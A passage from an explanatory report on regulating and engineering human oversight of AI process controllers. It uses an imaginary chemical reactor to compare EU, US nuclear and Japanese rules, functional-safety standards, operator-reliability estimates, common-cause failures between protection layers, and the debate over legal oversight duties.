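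The 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate machinery regulation. White & Case explain that companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but under the amendment they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

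### Voluntary guidance and technical standards

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners is not legally binding, but it is closer to a plant engineer's work than the AI Act is. Where an AI system actively changes control logic, the agencies recommend adding points at which a person has to intervene. Safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the plant can trigger these interventions. On the reactor, the AI system could run without approval in steady conditions but would need it within 2 °C of the 160 °C limit, after a change of raw material, or whenever two thermometers disagree by more than 1 °C.

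The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI system's performance falls too low, but they suggest no values. A plant could switch the reactor to its fallback controller if the temperature exceeds the AI system's 99.99 per cent confidence bound twice in one week. If the system is well calibrated and makes 2,016 proposals a week, the temperature would exceed the bound about 0.2 times a week. If the errors are independent, two or more such errors would occur in the same week by chance about once a year, which is a tolerable number of false stops.

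CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than plants. The main exception is the joint work of the standards bodies ISO and IEC on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it.

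TR 5469 distinguishes uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. The AI can be part of the function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly or have no influence on it. The reactor's AI system is outside the safety trip but affects it indirectly, because every dangerous setpoint can make the trip necessary. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which unlike TR 5469 contains requirements. It was still a draft in 2025.

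IEC 61508, the established standard for functional safety, rates protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, where the function fails 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, to SIL 4, where it fails less than once in 10,000 times. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above.

### Definite requirements in nuclear power

US nuclear regulations are far more specific about who may control a reactor. Section 50.54 of title 10 of the federal code allows only licensed operators to manipulate controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Other equipment that may affect the power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. One general consent might not be enough for an AI system that adjusted such equipment every five minutes. The rules do not forbid automation itself, since conventional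 controllers already adjust power in some reactors.

A separate design criterion requires that if a component shared by the control and protection systems fails, the remaining protection must still meet all requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. On the imaginary reactor, this would rule out using one thermometer, with no backup, for both the AI system and the trip.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance on when a nuclear plant may rely on operators if its digital protection system fails. The plant has to show by analysis that the operators would have more time than they need to respond, test this with crews on a simulator, and monitor afterwards that the result still holds. These rules may change, because a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations.

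*Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, by Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, describes work in Japan on a draft guideline for machine learning in nuclear plants. Japan already has such a guideline for refineries and chemical plants.

### Japan's four levels

The guidelines of the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes assign each machine-learning component a "risk avoidance" level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Higher levels require more thorough analysis, data and testing. The table below determines the level. An asterisk means the table is not enough and engineers need a full SIL assessment.

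| Worst consequence | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms it | Output is only supplementary information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | * | * | * |
| Other injuries needing treatment, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | * | * | 0.2 |
| Very slight injury, or smaller direct damage | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
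| The same, but people can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with direct control, human confirmation lowers the requirement in only one of the five rows. Restricting the AI system to supplementary information lowers it more often, but not where people could die.

An external safety mechanism, such as the reactor's validator, lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but only if it runs continuously and its design is based on a SIL assessment. It does not lower the level where the table shows an asterisk.

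After a full assessment, engineers can assign the learned component at most SIL 1, which corresponds to level 1. The council prohibits SIL 2 or higher because of the danger. It also warns that meeting level 1 does not in itself qualify a component as SIL 1 equipment.

For the imaginary reactor, the result depends mainly on the trip. A burst vessel could kill people, so without the trip the reactor belongs in the top row, whether or not an operator approves each setpoint. But the guidelines allow engineers to consider independent safety systems of proven reliability when judging the worst consequence. If the trip reliably shuts the reactor down and the only damage is lost production, the AI system could qualify for level 0.

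That would be too generous if the AI system made the trip necessary ten times a year. The table distinguishes misjudgments by their consequences but not by their frequency, which is assumed to be high in every case. A company that relies on the trip therefore has to check whether the trip's proven reliability is enough for the number of demands the AI system will cause.

The plant guidelines have no legal force of their own. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), a March 2021 notice to local fire authorities about the revised edition, describes its contents as advice. The agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the changes in that edition, including seven worked cases and an explanation of how the method relates to traditional plant risk assessment. This second edition appears to be the latest. It builds on the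 first edition of a general machine-learning quality guideline from AIST, a national research institute, which has since published a third edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2022).

### Credit for an operator's response

Process engineers commonly compare protective measures with layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of the event that could start an accident by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

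accidents per year = starting events per year · P₁ · P₂ · P₃

A protection layer that fails once in ten demands is credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten. It can receive credit only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the starting event and the other layers, and can be audited.

The US-based Center for Chemical Process Safety, in its 2001 book *Layer of Protection Analysis*, suggests a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response, but only if the operator has a clear and reliable signal, a simple action with written instructions, and at least ten minutes to act.

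The reactor's alarm does not meet the last condition when the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, because the operator has only five minutes before the trip. Engineers can then claim no credit for the operator's response. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has 20 minutes, and engineers can claim a factor of ten for the same alarm. They therefore have to assess each kind of upset separately.

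Approving setpoints does not fit these conditions well at any speed. The operator gets no alarm when one of the day's 288 proposals is dangerous, and some of the information on the screen comes from the AI system. A plant that wants to claim a factor of ten for approval should therefore prove it. If its operators catch all 29 realistic errors inserted as a test, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 10 per cent of errors of that kind, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If they miss one, the plant needs a longer test.

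IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, further limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim. For a protection layer that runs through the ordinary control system, the plant may claim a factor of ten at most. If the control system itself caused the problem, only one such layer counts. Assuming that the reactor's AI system is part of the control system, the plant could claim only a factor of ten in total for an alarm and an input check that both run on it. To count both, the plant would have to build one of them to the safety standard on separate equipment.

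### Estimating human reliability

The figure of 0.1 is a convention. Engineers who need a more specific estimate can use methods from the nuclear industry. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC relates the chance of a missed diagnosis to the time since the first clear signal.

| Time available | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
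| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

These values rest largely on expert judgment and may be optimistic for a plant where operators rarely intervene. Without AI support, participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant took 13 minutes on average to correct the hardest upset, although this figure includes the time spent carrying out the correction.

A later NRC method, SPAR-H, starts with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for the circumstances. The factor is 10 for barely enough time and 50 for missing or misleading instruments. An operator of the reactor with barely enough time would fail in 10 per cent of cases, and one with enough time but a misleading thermometer in 50 per cent. With both problems the product is 5, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the analyst has to assume that the operator will fail. The multipliers are rough and come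 from conventional control rooms, but they show that one fixed figure for "the operator" cannot cover both ordinary days and sensor failures.

Swain and Guttmann also give formulas for two people whose errors are related. If the first person misses a share N of errors, and the second depends heavily on the first, the second misses

(1 + N) / 2

of the errors that reach them. With N at 10 per cent this is 55 per cent, so two approvers together miss 5.5 per cent of dangerous proposals, not the 1 per cent that independent approvers would miss. The formula agrees well with the earlier assumption that a second approver at the reactor would catch about half of what the first missed.

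### Layers that fail together

Suppose the reactor has an operator who approves each setpoint, an input check and the safety trip. The operator and the input check each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases, and the trip fails once in a hundred demands. If all three are independent, the reactor passes its hard limit without a shutdown

10.5 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.00105 times a year,

or about once in 950 years.

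Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous cases defeat the operator and the input check together, for example because both rely on the same faulty thermometer. In the other 95 per cent, they fail independently as before. The frequency becomes

10.5 · (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1 · 0.1) · 0.01 = 0.0062 times a year,

which is once in 160 years, or about six times as often.

| Share of cases that defeat both | Limit passed without a shutdown | Compared with independent layers |
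|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | once in 950 years | 1 |
| 1 per cent | once in 480 years | 2 times as often |
| 5 per cent | once in 160 years | 6 times as often |
| 10 per cent | once in 87 years | 11 times as often |

With a share of 5 per cent, about a third of each layer's misses have a common cause. This is more than the 1 to 10 per cent that engineers often assume for duplicated hardware, but the operator and the input check in this example use the same thermometer rather than two similar ones.

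Shared failures also change which improvement is more worthwhile. If better training and displays cut the operator's miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent in cases without a shared failure, the frequency falls by only about 14 per cent, from 0.0062 to 0.0053 a year. A second thermometer that halves the proportion of shared failures reduces it by over 40 per cent, to 0.0036. If the layers were independent, improving the operator's miss rate would help more, because it would cut the frequency tenfold.

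The trip's independence matters even more. If one dangerous case in 1,000 got past all three layers, that would add 0.0105 accidents a year, more than everything else in the calculation.

If the company accepted one such failure in 10,000 years, the trip could fail no more than once in about 1,050 demands if the layers were independent, and no more than once in about 6,200 with the shared failures. Both values are within SIL 3, which covers one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands, but the second leaves much less margin. IEC 61508 uses a failure probability per demand only for functions that act no more than once a year. With 10.5 demands a year, the reactor would exceed that limit, so the calculation is valid only if the other layers stop most dangerous proposals.

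### The dispute over oversight duties

Critics argue that a legal duty of human oversight can do harm by making an unsafe system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He also argued that the policies shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors who choose an algorithm to the staff who use it. He proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm and show that any planned human oversight works, and then to submit the decision to democratic review.

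The European examples give his first argument some support. The Commission treats operator checks as a reason to leave some grid systems out of the high-risk category, without asking how often operators catch errors. Japan's council also lowers its requirements when a person confirms the output, but only where the possible harm is slight.

The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe supports the second. Investigators had also blamed the company, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position, who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, a "moral crumple zone".

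Defenders of oversight duties reply that someone must have the authority to stop a dangerous process and must answer for the result. CISA and its partners state that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", because people also build the tools that provide it. A legal duty can also strengthen the operator's position. It requires the developer to supply a working stop function, and Article 26 requires the plant to give the operator training and authority, which makes it harder for a manager to punish a cautious interruption. A validator cannot take over this role when its designers did not foresee the danger.

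Green's evidence concerns government decisions, such as risk scores in courts, where errors are often hard to recognise even afterwards. A plant can usually measure within minutes whether the reactor became too hot, and it can test its operators with inserted errors. His demand for proof before use is therefore easier to meet in a plant than in a court. A plant without such proof can still give operators full authority to refuse, override and interrupt, while leaving them out of its risk calculation. With only the input check and the trip, the reactor's temperature would pass the hard limit about once in 95 years, assuming the two fail independently. To return to once in 950 years, the plant would need a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100.
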